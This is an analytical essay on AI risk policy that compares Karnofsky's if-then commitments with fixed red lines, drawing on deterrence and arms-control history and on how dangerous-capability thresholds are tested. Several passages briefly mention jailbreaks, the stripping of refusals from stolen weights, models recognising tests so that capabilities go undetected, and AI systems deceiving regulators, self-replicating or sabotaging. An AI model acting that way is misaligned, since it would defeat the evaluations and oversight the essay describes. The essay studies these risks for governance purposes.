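# If-then commitments and fixed red lines in AI risk policy

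## Karnofsky's proposal and the idea of a fixed red line

If-then commitments and fixed red lines are two kinds of rule for limiting the catastrophic risks of advanced AI, such as its use in making biological weapons. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises that if one of its models reaches a specified capability, specified safeguards will be in place, and that it will pause work until they are. A fixed red line bans an act, a use or a kind of system regardless of safeguards. Safeguards are measures that lower the risk from a model, such as training it to refuse dangerous questions or protecting its weights from theft. The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone who has them can run it and remove its restrictions.

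Many large AI companies now use if-then commitments, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a key part of the safety frameworks that developers publish. Fixed red lines appear in some laws, and scientists and campaigners have asked for more of them.

### Where the if-then idea came from

The conditional approach took shape in 2023 at METR, a non-profit then called ARC Evals that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) described a policy in which a developer states what level of capability it can handle with its present safeguards, and at what point it would have to stop until they improve. METR credited the researcher Paul Christiano with much of the content, and Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter with help on framing and language. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, issued its own Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)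 the same month. That November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described each of the policy's safety levels as having "an if-then structure" (*Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*).

In *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) asked the major AI companies to promptly lay out "if-then commitments" to apply until regulation was ready. Karnofsky adopted the term, crediting an earlier paper, in a primer that the Carnegie Endowment published in September 2024. He had spent the previous year privately urging companies to make such commitments, and he wanted people outside that circle to see the idea's promise and its weak points. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and, as Karnofsky (2026) recounts in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, led the rewrite that removed the pause commitment from the company's policy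 in February 2026.

### The weapons example

Most of the Carnegie paper is a single worked example about the danger that an AI model could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people know how to make such weapons, and even fewer also want to. Karnofsky cites an estimate, from testimony to the US Congress, that about 30,000 people could assemble an influenza virus from a published genome sequence. A model that did the expert's job well enough would make that knowledge available to anyone who could use the model.

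Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding "jailbreaks", patterns of dialogue that get a model to answer anyway. Even if a model refused every dangerous request, someone who had its weights could remove the refusals with a little further training. So the commitment has to cover both what users can get out of the model and who can get hold of its weights.

Karnofsky starts from what he calls a tripwire capability, the AI ability that triggers the "then" part of the commitment. Here it is the ability to advise a malicious actor interactively, giving that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In his notes, he describes someone who probably has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise or experience. He gives more than 10 percent as an example of a "substantial chance."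 He leaves "catastrophically damaging" open but offers Covid-19, with an estimated 7 to 13 million excess deaths, as one reference point.

The developer of a model with this capability may deploy it only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting the advice, and may store it only where a terrorist individual or group would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot do both should not "deploy or even store" the model until it can.

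The word "store" makes this rule severe. Read literally, it would require a company to delete such a model if it discovered that its security wasn't good enough. A year earlier, METR had recommended something milder: a developer in that position should secure the weights as well as it could and build no more such models until its security was good enough. The security standard in Karnofsky's example covers terrorists but not foreign intelligence services, which he thinks probably no company can shut out completely. He also sees a case for forbidding the public release of the weights of any model past the tripwire, since anyone could remove the restrictions from a released model, but he treats this as an open question because open models bring large benefits.

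The Carnegie paper adds a safety buffer so that developers don't find out that a model has crossed the tripwire only after building it. Capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do a specified dangerous thing, mostly set tasks easier than the real one. A model that fails the easier task is unlikely to manage the real one. When a model begins to pass, the developer acts as though the tripwire were near and probably pauses further development, without waiting for proof that the model has crossed it. Under its first policy, Anthropic planned to test at every fourfold increase in effective compute (training computation, adjusted for better methods) and aimed for a sixfold buffer, so that a model could not go from safe to dangerous between two tests. A later section covers the harder question of how to choose a tripwire and test for it.

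Karnofsky also suggests that early, voluntary commitments contain an escape clause that lets a company stop complying if someone who does not observe the commitments is close to building more capable models. The wording he borrows from METR in a note sets much stricter conditions. The company must have strong reason to think that others are going ahead with comparably dangerous models, and it must have exhausted its other means of reducing the risk. It must also tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work is no longer safe, and answer for the decision to proceed. Karnofsky did not expect anyone to need the clause soon, because he thought a small number of developers, most already interested in such commitments, would build the next generation of leading models.

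Karnofsky's main argument for if-then commitments is that people who disagree about AI can still agree on the rule. Someone who expects dangerous models next year gets protection, while someone who thinks they are decades off, or will never come, gives up little beyond the cost of running tests. Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, makes the same case from his experience as METR's policy director, and adds that a written commitment leads companies to hire security and safety staff they would not otherwise have hired. The argument depends on accurate tests, however. If the tests miss a dangerous capability, the worried party has given up its protection and gained nothing in return. If they raise false alarms, the sceptic pays for unnecessary safeguards. METR made its own version of the argument conditional on evaluations being "sufficiently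 accurate".

### From promises to law, and the limits Karnofsky concedes

Karnofsky intended the voluntary stage to be temporary. In the Carnegie paper's timeline, companies, governments and civil society groups publish more if-then commitments over one to two years, while those that already have them learn which tests and safeguards are practical. Formal industry standards and outside audits then begin to check whether companies keep their commitments. Once the practices are mature enough to write into standards, "imaginably" about two years on, legislators can turn the ones that work into regulation. In 2024, he thought it was too early for governments to prescribe particular commitments.

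This order of events matters because voluntary commitments alone are unlikely to keep risks low, which is the largest limit Karnofsky concedes. He expects companies to race towards large commercial opportunities whatever they have published. He also expects the capabilities to get cheaper, so more developers will reach them and it will become less likely that all of them follow the same practice. He concludes that the framework will need regulation and probably international coordination, and that governments should hold developers to stricter rules than developers would write for themselves. METR had said much the same in 2023, and it reworded its page that October after readers worried that people would see RSPs as a good substitute for regulation.

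Karnofsky's other concessions are narrower, but some are serious. Probably no one will ever be able to rule out completely that a model has a tripwire capability, since better prompting or later training may bring out what the tests missed. If-then commitments are well suited to sudden catastrophes that can be prevented in advance, but poorly suited to harms that build up through many small incidents. Today's tripwires may turn out to address the wrong risks. And if rules bind only some developers, the responsible ones may fall behind the rest. Karnofsky replies, correctly, that nearly every way of reducing AI risk has this last problem, but that doesn't make the problem any smaller.

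Karnofsky also warned that if extremely dangerous capabilities arrived within a few years, the framework might not be ready for them. Later events support this warning. In September 2024 he judged that even the best models were not close to the tripwire. Eight months later Anthropic activated the safeguards its policy required for this kind of weapons risk. Karnofsky later wrote that the company did so because it felt it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. On his timeline, the world was then still in the stage of voluntary promises.

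### Fixed red lines and the Beijing statement

People who want fixed red lines start from the thought that some outcomes are too bad to manage and that the right course is to forbid whatever leads to them. In March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between scientists from China and the West, gathered in Beijing and drew up a list. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes five limits, which its signatories call a non-exhaustive list:

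- No AI system should be capable of making copies of itself, or of improving itself, "without explicit human approval and assistance". Building new systems of similar or greater ability counts.
- No AI system should act to increase its power and influence unduly.
- No AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
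- No AI system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- No AI system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it is likely or able to cross any of the other lines.

The scientists put the burden on developers to show convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from their next meeting in Venice in September 2024, they also asked frontier developers to demonstrate this to the authorities of their own countries.

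The list is less absolute than its title suggests. The rule on self-improvement is partly conditional, because it allows an AI system to copy or improve itself if a human has explicitly approved and helped. Companies run many copies of a model at once, so a flat ban on copying would end ordinary deployment, and a ban on all improvement would cover engineers who use a model to help build the next one. Words of degree, such as "unduly", "substantially" and "serious", soften other lines, and someone has to decide what these words mean before anyone can apply those lines.

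A second difficulty is that writers on AI use "red line" in two senses, one of which is a ban. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site that also presents the September 2025 Global Call for AI Red Lines, defines red lines as "specific, non-negotiable prohibitions". Some of these restrict what people do with AI, such as a ban on using it for mass surveillance in public spaces. Others restrict how the system itself is designed, for example by requiring it to refuse every request for help with biological weapons, however cleverly the user words it.

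In the other sense, a red line is a threshold that should trigger a large response when crossed. Bengio and colleagues used the term this way in the sentence that introduced if-then commitments, which said that companies should state what they will do if they find "red-line capabilities" in their systems. Painter speaks of "conditional redlines" that trigger stronger security. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) places a "Yellow Line" of early-warning thresholds before the red line, with stricter testing and safeguards for any model that passes the yellow one. This is similar to Karnofsky's buffer.

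The two senses often appear together. The OECD article defines red lines as non-negotiable, but one of its examples, the statement that 27 countries and the EU signed in Seoul in 2024, is conditional, since it concerns thresholds that developers must not cross "without effective mitigation". *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces red lines to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which call for "prohibition rather than managed mitigation". A note a few paragraphs later puts the EU's outright bans on certain AI systems under the same heading as a Californian law that, as the paper describes it, has developers assess catastrophic risks and publish their plans for mitigating them. A politician who calls for red lines may therefore be asking for a ban, which is a fixed red line, or for something very like Karnofsky's proposal,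 which is not.

### One risk under both rules

A rule for the weapons risk Karnofsky describes could be either an if-then commitment or a fixed red line. Under the if-then commitment, a developer may deploy and store a model past the tripwire only with the two safeguards in place, and must otherwise wait unless the escape clause applies. The fixed red line would prohibit anyone from building, keeping or running a model with that capability, however well they guard it.

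| The model | If-then commitment with an escape clause | Fixed red line |
|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold | Go ahead | Go ahead |
| Above it, with adequate safeguards | Go ahead | Forbidden |
| Above it, without them | Wait | Forbidden |
| Above it, without them, while a competitor presses ahead | May go ahead, if the clause's conditions hold | Forbidden |

An if-then commitment and a fixed ban have the same effect on a model below the threshold, and neither requires much of the developer beyond testing. If a model is above the threshold and lacks the required safeguards, the developer must at first stop under either rule. Under the if-then commitment, the developer can resume once the safeguards exist, but the fixed ban stays in place.

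An if-then commitment allows a company to run a model with a dangerous capability if its safeguards are adequate, while a fixed red line forbids building the model at all. The case for allowing it is that dangerous and useful knowledge come together. METR expected the ability to help with bioweapons to arrive alongside very beneficial abilities, for example in medical research, and a ban on the capability would forfeit those too. The case against is that, under a voluntary commitment, the company that wants to sell the model also judges whether its safeguards are adequate. If it is wrong about jailbreaks or its own security, the weapons advice gets out. A ban on building the model does not depend on that judgement, though it still depends on someone recognising the capability in time.

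The two approaches also differ when a competitor presses ahead, but only because of the escape clause. Without the clause, an if-then developer must wait, just as it would with no competitor. The clause's effect depends heavily on its wording. Karnofsky's one-sentence version lets the developer continue if a rival outside the commitments is close to a more capable model. METR's version lets it continue only after it has tried everything else and is ready to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work is unsafe. Both versions assume that if careful developers stop and careless ones do not, the careless ones will set the level of risk. A fixed red line makes no allowance for this, so its supporters have to rely on everyone being bound by it.

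The ban in this comparison is stricter than what the scientists wrote in Beijing. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account of the meeting by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the red lines as prohibiting the development of such systems. But the weapons line in the IDAIS statement prohibits only systems that substantially increase anyone's ability to design these weapons. A model that has the knowledge but never reveals it, and that nobody can steal, arguably doesn't do this. On that reading, the Beijing scientists would let the well-guarded model run, as Karnofsky would, and would differ from him only over the competitor, since their statement has no escape clause.

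## What each idea shares with diplomacy and arms control

Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment paper shares some vocabulary with arms control and deterrence ("tripwire", "escape clause"), and "red line" is also a diplomat's phrase. The paper also shares a structure with those fields, which is to write down a condition in advance and attach a consequence to it. That structure carries over fairly well from arms control but rather badly from deterrence. The paper's main text does not argue from either field. Its one outside model is biosafety, which it introduces by quoting Anthropic's policy, whose safety levels loosely follow US government rules for handling dangerous biological materials.

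### Tripwires in deterrence

In deterrence, one government tries to stop another from doing something by threatening to respond. A diplomatic red line is the act that would bring the response. It is hard to make the threat believable. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling observed that nobody doubted American troops would defend California, but that he had heard Frenchmen doubt they would defend France. A government that threatens to fight for someone else's territory may well prefer not to fight if that territory is attacked, and its opponent knows this.

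Schelling's answer was to give up the choice beforehand. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so an enemy who sees this has to plan for a fight. He thought the Western garrison in West Berlin, the kind of force strategists call a tripwire, worked on the same principle. Its 12,000 troops, 7,000 of them American, could not have held off the Soviet army, but they could die in a manner that "guarantees that the action cannot stop there". A president would find it much harder to avoid responding to their deaths than to get out of a treaty.

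Karnofsky's tripwire serves a different purpose from the tripwire in nuclear strategy. The strategist Glenn Snyder wrote in 1961 that a tripwire was meant to implicate the outside nuclear powers by something stronger than a treaty, not to show that an attack had taken place, which would be obvious anyway. A tripwire capability in AI shows a developer that a model has become dangerous, but it does not make the developer more likely to respond.

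Schelling also warned about loopholes. The West had committed itself firmly to the western sectors of Berlin, which its troops occupied, but only vaguely to the city as a whole. When the Wall went up in 1961, Western governments could read their obligation as not requiring force, and did. How the West would respond to an attack on West Berlin was also vague, but Schelling thought this vagueness helped, because it left the Soviets facing a process that might get out of hand. An if-then commitment gains nothing from an unclear "then", because a security team needs to know what to build.

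*The Truth About Tripwires* (Reiter and Poast, 2021) argues that strategists have overrated small forces as tripwires, because deaths do not reliably produce a demand for revenge. In October 1941, attacks on two American destroyers killed 126 men. President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation, and naval recruitment fell by 15 percent. American forces eventually left Beirut and Mogadishu after losing peacekeepers there in 1983 and 1993. Survey experiments give mixed results, and the only one that asked directly about troops stationed abroad found effects that were small, limited to certain scenarios or absent.

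Even an attacker who expects retaliation may try a fait accompli, taking ground so quickly that the defender judges winning it back not worth the losses. In a 2016 RAND war game, Russian forces reached the outskirts of Riga and Tallinn in about 60 hours. Archives opened since Schelling wrote indicate that neither Stalin nor Khrushchev intended to invade West Berlin, so the tripwire force there, the most famous example of success, may not have prevented an invasion. Reiter and Poast favor sending enough troops to change the local balance of power. They point to Korea, where in their account a substantial American force deterred a Northern attack in 1949 but a small one failed to in 1950.

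Slack, however, argues in a doctoral dissertation that scholars have underestimated the political power of small forces, and sets out conditions under which they do deter. Schelling (1980) wrote in *The strategy of conflict* that the probability that a tripwire works can vary across a range, and that it is a mistake to suppose it simply works or doesn't.

For AI policy, the useful part of this dispute is the distinction between being willing to respond and being able to. A developer can sincerely intend to act on its tripwire and still have no adequate safeguard ready when a model reaches it.

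### Tying hands and sinking costs

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways a government can get others to believe it. One is to tie its hands by arranging to suffer later if it backs down, typically because voters will punish a leader who makes a threat and then abandons it. Fearon calls these penalties audience costs. The other is to sink costs by spending money now on something like mobilising troops.

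Suppose a leader gains *v* by fighting for some stake, loses *c* in the war, and gets zero by giving way. She fights if *v* − *c* > 0. If she has tied her hands with an audience cost *a*, giving way is worth −*a*, so she fights if *v* − *c* > −*a*. She will therefore carry out her threat over some stakes that would not otherwise have justified a war. If she has instead spent *m* on mobilisation, she has lost *m* whether or not she fights. She now fights if *v* − *c* − *m* > −*m*, but the *m* cancels, so she is exactly as likely to fight as before. The spending persuades only because a leader who cared little about the stake would not have paid for it.

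In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal. Tying their hands carries a greater risk of war, but leaders do better with it on average because they incur sunk costs every time and audience costs only after a retreat.

Governments seem to disagree with the advice to tie their hands. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that states usually avoid doing so, because a government with no way out can end up in the wrong war. By his account, every alliance treaty since 1945 is flexible enough to let a signatory stay out of an ally's war without breaking the treaty. When leaders do tie their hands, they tie them as loosely as they think will work. Reiter limits the claim to commitments to go to war, where a mistake does so much harm. For other commitments, he expects people to weigh credibility against flexibility case by case.

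Both methods have counterparts in AI. A published promise to pause ties a company's hands to the extent that its staff, customers or regulators would punish it for breaking the promise. Early spending on the security of model weights is a sunk cost, but it also makes the promise easier to keep, whereas mobilising troops, in Fearon's account, does not change the later choice of whether to fight.

### The Syrian red line

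On 20 August 2012, President Obama told reporters that the movement or use of a large quantity of chemical weapons in Syria's civil war would be a red line and would "change my calculus". He did not say what he would do. On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus. The US government held the Syrian government responsible and put the death toll at 1,429. Obama prepared a strike, then on 31 August asked Congress to authorise it first. Neither chamber held a full vote. In September, Russia and the United States agreed on a plan for Syria to surrender its chemical weapons, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the last shipment left the country in June 2014.

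Critics said that Obama had damaged American credibility everywhere, and some blamed the episode for Russia's seizure of Crimea the following spring. Their argument rests on what Schelling called the interdependence of commitments. He wrote that the United States had to react in one place so that the Soviets would believe it would react in another. The argument still recurs, and Reiter notes that Republicans have linked the 2021 withdrawal from Afghanistan to Russia's invasion of Ukraine six months later.

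On the other side, political scientists such as Daryl Press hold that leaders judge a threat mainly by the current power and interests of the country making it, and pay little attention to whether that country kept its word elsewhere. If so, Russia's leaders learned little from American hesitation over Syria about what the United States would do for a NATO member. Obama's defenders add that his threat led Syria to give up more chemical weapons than a few days of bombing would have destroyed.

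The claim about Crimea is very hard to test because it depends on what Russian leaders were thinking. The narrower claim, that Syria's government learned something about its own risks, has better support. In April 2017 it used sarin again, at Khan Shaykhun, which also means it had not given up all its chemical weapons. That time the United States responded with missiles.

The ban on chemical weapons is a fixed red line, while Obama's statement about Syria was a conditional threat meant to enforce it. Any fixed red line for AI will need a similar threat, and someone willing to carry it out, because a ban does not itself specify the consequences of breaking it.

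### Conditional limits in 1936 and 1979

Arms control offers closer parallels to the if-then commitment, because governments put conditions on their own weapons in writing. The United States, Britain and France signed the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, usually called the Second London Naval Treaty, on 25 March 1936. It limited the guns on new battleships to a calibre of 14 inches. But if any party to the Washington treaty of 1922 had not agreed to this limit by the time the new treaty took effect, or by 1 April 1937 at the latest, the limit would rise to 16 inches.

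The clause named no country, but everyone knew that Japan was the one that mattered. In May 1936, Norman Davis told the US Senate that Japan and Italy had not yet signed (*Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis*, 1936). According to a State Department telegram, Britain planned to tell Japan as the deadline approached that the other naval powers had agreed, with an exception for two Soviet ships, and that Japan must decide whether to be the only one opposed. Japan declined on 27 March 1937, as the British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, confirmed in Parliament (Hansard, 1937). In June the State Department asked the other powers again whether they would keep to the 14-inch limit.

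The United States then redesigned its new battleships to carry nine 16-inch guns instead of twelve 14-inch ones, according to the Naval Historical Center's *North Carolina Class (BB-55 & BB-56), 1937 Building Program*. Their armour was still designed to stop 14-inch shells. Britain had already gone ahead with 14-inch guns for its own new class and kept them. A conditional limit can leave a party that prepares early to comply worse off than one that waits.

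The treaty had a second condition, in Article 25, that was closer to the escape clauses in AI policy. If a country outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired a ship beyond the limits, each signatory could depart from them as far as its security required. The signatory first had to tell the others what it planned and why, consult them on keeping the departure small, and wait three months. Karnofsky's one-sentence escape clause has much the same trigger but doesn't require notice, consultation or a waiting period.

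Article 25 proved awkward to use. By March 1938 Washington wanted bigger battleships, but the State Department (1938) saw serious objections to relying on the article without completely convincing evidence. Japan had in fact met the condition four months earlier, when it secretly laid down the *Yamato*, with 18.1-inch guns, but nobody could prove it. The signatories invoked Article 25 anyway, and on 30 June, according to Hansard (1938), they raised the limit on a battleship's displacement from 35,000 to 45,000 tons and left the gun limit at 16 inches. Using the escape clause did not end the limits altogether, even though Washington had said in March that it wanted no upper limit.

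On 12 December 1979, NATO made a planned missile build-up conditional. The Soviet Union was deploying SS-20 missiles that could reach Western Europe. NATO announced that it would station 572 American missiles there from 1983 (108 Pershing IIs and 464 cruise missiles), and offered negotiations that could reduce that number. The talks had produced no agreement when the first missiles arrived in late 1983, and the Soviet delegation walked out. Four years later the United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty, which eliminated all their ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres.

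NATO's decision set a date, a number, and a default that took effect unless someone acted to stop it, all of which AI commitments mostly lack. Its default was to arm, which NATO did when its condition for holding back went unmet, whereas an AI developer whose safeguards are not ready is supposed to wait.

### A promise about oneself

| Commitment | Condition | What follows | Who brings the condition about |
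|---|---|---|---|
| West Berlin garrison | Soviet attack | A wider war of unstated size | The opponent |
| Obama on Syria, 2012 | Chemical weapons moved or used on a large scale | An unstated response | The opponent |
| Naval gun limit, 1936 | Any Washington power refuses 14 inches | Limit rises to 16 inches | Any one of five powers |
| NATO, 1979 | Talks do not remove the need | Missiles arrive from 1983 | Both sides |
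| Karnofsky's weapons example | A model reaches the tripwire capability | Safeguards, or a pause | The developer |

A deterrent threat succeeds when nobody ever has to carry it out. If the Soviets never attack, the garrison in Berlin survives, and the threat costs only the money needed to keep soldiers there. An if-then commitment, by contrast, cannot deter a capability, and it works only if developers pay for the safeguards or stop when they reach the tripwire. They should expect to reach it, because they are trying to build more capable models.

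Governments and AI developers have different reasons for keeping their promises. A government carries out a threat it would rather not carry out because it wants opponents to believe the next one. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling summed up his early insight as the thought that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". By contrast, an AI developer's aim is the restraint itself. The developer keeps its promise because the danger is real, or because it would lose staff, customers or the trust of regulators if it broke the promise. If it comes to doubt the danger, or thinks that nobody will mind much, no adversary is waiting to exploit its retreat.

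A company that writes its own safety policy can benefit from gaps in it. In Berlin, by contrast, the Soviets stood to benefit from gaps in the Western commitment, so Western governments had a strong interest in closing them.

The deterrence analogy fits somewhat better when a commitment is meant to influence rivals. Karnofsky hopes that if-then commitments will start a "race to the top", in which developers compete on safeguards. A company might also promise to pause if its competitors do. But such a promise, like the 1936 naval treaty, sets a limit that each party accepts only if the others do, and the parties need a way to find out what the others are building. The treaty required signatories to report each new warship at least four months before laying its keel, but Japan was outside the treaty and had no such duty.

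Schelling mentioned one device that fits self-restraint. The lawyer Roger Fisher, writing about disarmament, proposed writing international obligations into each country's domestic law, so that a government would enforce them against itself. Alongside this, Schelling cited a 1940 Swiss order under which soldiers were to treat any instruction to stop fighting as enemy propaganda if Switzerland was attacked. The equivalent for an AI company would be needing the consent of a regulator, or perhaps a board, before loosening its own policy.

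### Red lines between states, 2025 and 2026

The most prominent attempt to get governments to agree on AI red lines is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched it at the United Nations in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 winners of Nobel Prizes or the Turing Award. It urges governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, and to have them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms".

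The organisers' own plan is much more modest than their headline demand. They suggest that by the end of 2026, either the UN General Assembly could pass a resolution welcoming the red lines and inviting negotiations, or a group of willing states could issue a statement opening talks on a treaty. Either step would only start a process that, under the headline demand, should be complete by then.

The call doesn't endorse a particular list of red lines, and its examples include both bans and conditions, as the OECD article's do. One would forbid giving AI systems the authority to launch nuclear weapons, while another would forbid only the "uncontrolled release" of AI agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure. OpenAI has undertaken to halt development of a model with critical cyber capabilities until it has specified adequate safeguards, and the organisers count this as an early red line.

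To show that such agreements are possible, the call cites treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, landmines and the ozone layer. These prove that rivals can agree on bans, in several cases during the Cold War, but they are weaker evidence that the bans hold. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectorate, and then ran a large secret weapons programme. The Chemical Weapons Convention does have inspectors, and the call credits it with the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes. But a state can keep weapons it has not declared, as Syria showed in 2017. The organisers accept that AI red lines would need verification, and propose an independent body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

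States could also sign an if-then commitment. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* (2024) recommends a treaty under which the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States, China and other countries would decide when AI has come too close to escaping human control. One reader objected that this postponed the crucial details. The objection is fair, though the naval powers could set a 14-inch limit on guns in their treaty only because everyone already knew how to measure them.

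The agreements governments have reached so far are narrow. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. This is the nearest thing to a fixed red line between the two leading AI powers, and it was probably easy to agree on, since neither had shown any wish to give AI that control. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the need for guardrails on AI at their 2026 summit. All 193 members of UNESCO have adopted a non-binding recommendation against using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. The Council of Europe's convention on AI binds the states that join it, but it sets general duties on human rights, democracy and the rule of law and does not regulate particular technologies.

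In September 2026, a leaders' call asked for frontier AI to remain under human control. A civil society text, the "Statement on RSI 2026", asked for limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, "until it can be done safely". The word "until" makes this demand conditional. As of early December 2026, less than four weeks before the Global Call's deadline, governments have not reached the agreement it asked for.

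## How anyone can tell that a threshold has been reached

Nobody can measure an AI model's ability to help a terrorist the way the naval powers of 1936 could measure a gun. Without such a measure, a developer doesn't know when its if-then commitment applies, and a government can't tell whether anyone has broken a ban.

### Choosing a tripwire

By the end of 2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published fairly detailed if-then policies, but none had explained how it arrived at its thresholds. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed five criteria for choosing them:

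- There is a plausible route to harm. A widely used model with the capability, and without special safeguards, would add to the risks society already faces.
- The safeguards may be hard to build. If they are quick and cheap, a developer can just adopt them and needs no conditional promise.
- The possible damage is very high. Karnofsky looked for a non-trivial chance of a catastrophe costing over $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing over $10 billion.
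- The description is specific enough for someone to design a demanding test from it.
- The capability might arrive fairly soon.

The damage criterion excludes many threats. A model might be very useful for fraud, for example, but early incidents could push banks to improve their detection before the losses became enormous. The criterion rests on rough estimates that Karnofsky and his collaborators made informally, when nobody had published an in-depth analysis of any of the threats. Karnofsky discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

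He ended up with six candidates, each with a sketch of how to test for it.

| Candidate tripwire capability | A demanding test |
|---|---|
| Advising a non-expert on making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon | Novices try harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty |
| Raising a mid-level state weapons programme to the standard of a top team | People with some expertise try harmless tasks that normally take leading experts |
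| Raising a mid-level state's cyber operations to the standard of the top intelligence services | Typical staff of such a programme attack partners who have agreed to it |
| Finding or exploiting valuable software flaws dramatically faster | Specialists see whether the model increases their rate of discovery |
| Making professional persuasion dramatically more cost-effective | A randomised trial compares an AI campaign with conventional methods |
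| Doing the work of a top AI company's research teams at similar cost, or dramatically speeding up AI progress | The model tries real research tasks, and the developer watches for acceleration |

Karnofsky thought the case for very high damage was probably weaker for the two cyber capabilities than for some of the others.

### From a trial with novices to a quiz

An experiment could in principle test directly for the first capability. Researchers would recruit determined, reasonably talented people without deep expertise and give them basic equipment, some money and some time. Half would have the model, and the other half only search engines and textbooks. Everyone would then try to make and release a weapon. If the people with the model succeeded fairly often, and more often than the rest, the model would be past the tripwire.

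Nobody can run that trial, because it would involve releasing weapons. A safe version would focus on the hardest steps and replace the dangerous pathogen with one that is about as hard to work with but doesn't spread between humans. Karnofsky uses the term "limit eval" for the hardest test that people could run within a year or so. For state programmes, he cites the Nth Country Experiment, in which the Livermore laboratory asked physicists who had just finished their doctorates to design a nuclear weapon without classified information.

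Such trials are slow and expensive, so developers mostly rely on easier tests, including multiple-choice questions that a computer can mark. Failing an easy test is reassuring if a model would have to pass it before it could pass the limit eval. Passing is much weaker evidence that the model has the dangerous capability, because a model that can answer questions about viruses may still be unable to coach a beginner through laboratory work. If a model does well even on the limit eval, Karnofsky thinks the developer should arguably assume a strong possibility that it has the capability, because there is no practical way left to check.

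Companies also disagree about the baseline for measuring how much a model helps people. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve company policies, nine of which contain capability thresholds. OpenAI measures a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI. Two companies could therefore test the same model properly and disagree about whether it has reached a threshold. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "measurable" risk tiers, but California's SB 53 requires large developers only to publish how they define and assess their thresholds.

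### What a score can hide

A low score may mean only that the testers did a poor job of bringing out what the model can do. In October 2024 Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low. It also said that, with its methods, it could not confidently predict the sixfold safety buffer it had promised in its first policy.

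Refusals also lower scores. A model trained to refuse questions about weapons will do badly on a weapons test whatever it knows, so Anthropic runs many of these tests on a version without that training. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, even this version sometimes refused, and it may have had worse scientific judgement than the finished model. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

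A high score can also overstate a model's ability if the questions and answers were in its training data, because the model may be reciting them. To avoid this, Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on unpublished RNA sequences from Dyno Therapeutics. The model had to work out from a small set of measurements which sequences would score well, then design better ones. It outscored at least three quarters of the 57 people who had taken the same test, and it is unlikely to have done so from memory. But designing sequences is only one step towards a weapon, and Anthropic describes the skill as "necessary but insufficient".

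Sometimes the scoring is unreliable. In another test, a model has to design DNA fragments that would get past gene-synthesis companies' screening. Anthropic found that the automatic scoring could pass designs that wouldn't work and fail some that might, and it plans to drop the test.

### Thresholds in use, 2025 and 2026

When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards (the third safety level in its policy) in May 2025, it was no longer confident in its case that the risk was low, but it had not shown that its model was dangerous. Over nine months later, Karnofsky wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a well-resourced randomised trial whose results were still pending. He calls this state the "grey zone" and now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single line between safe and dangerous. Bengio, Clare and colleagues report that several companies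 added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help.

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI R&D-4 threshold, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research work. But it said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to explain how it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing harmful goals of its own. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

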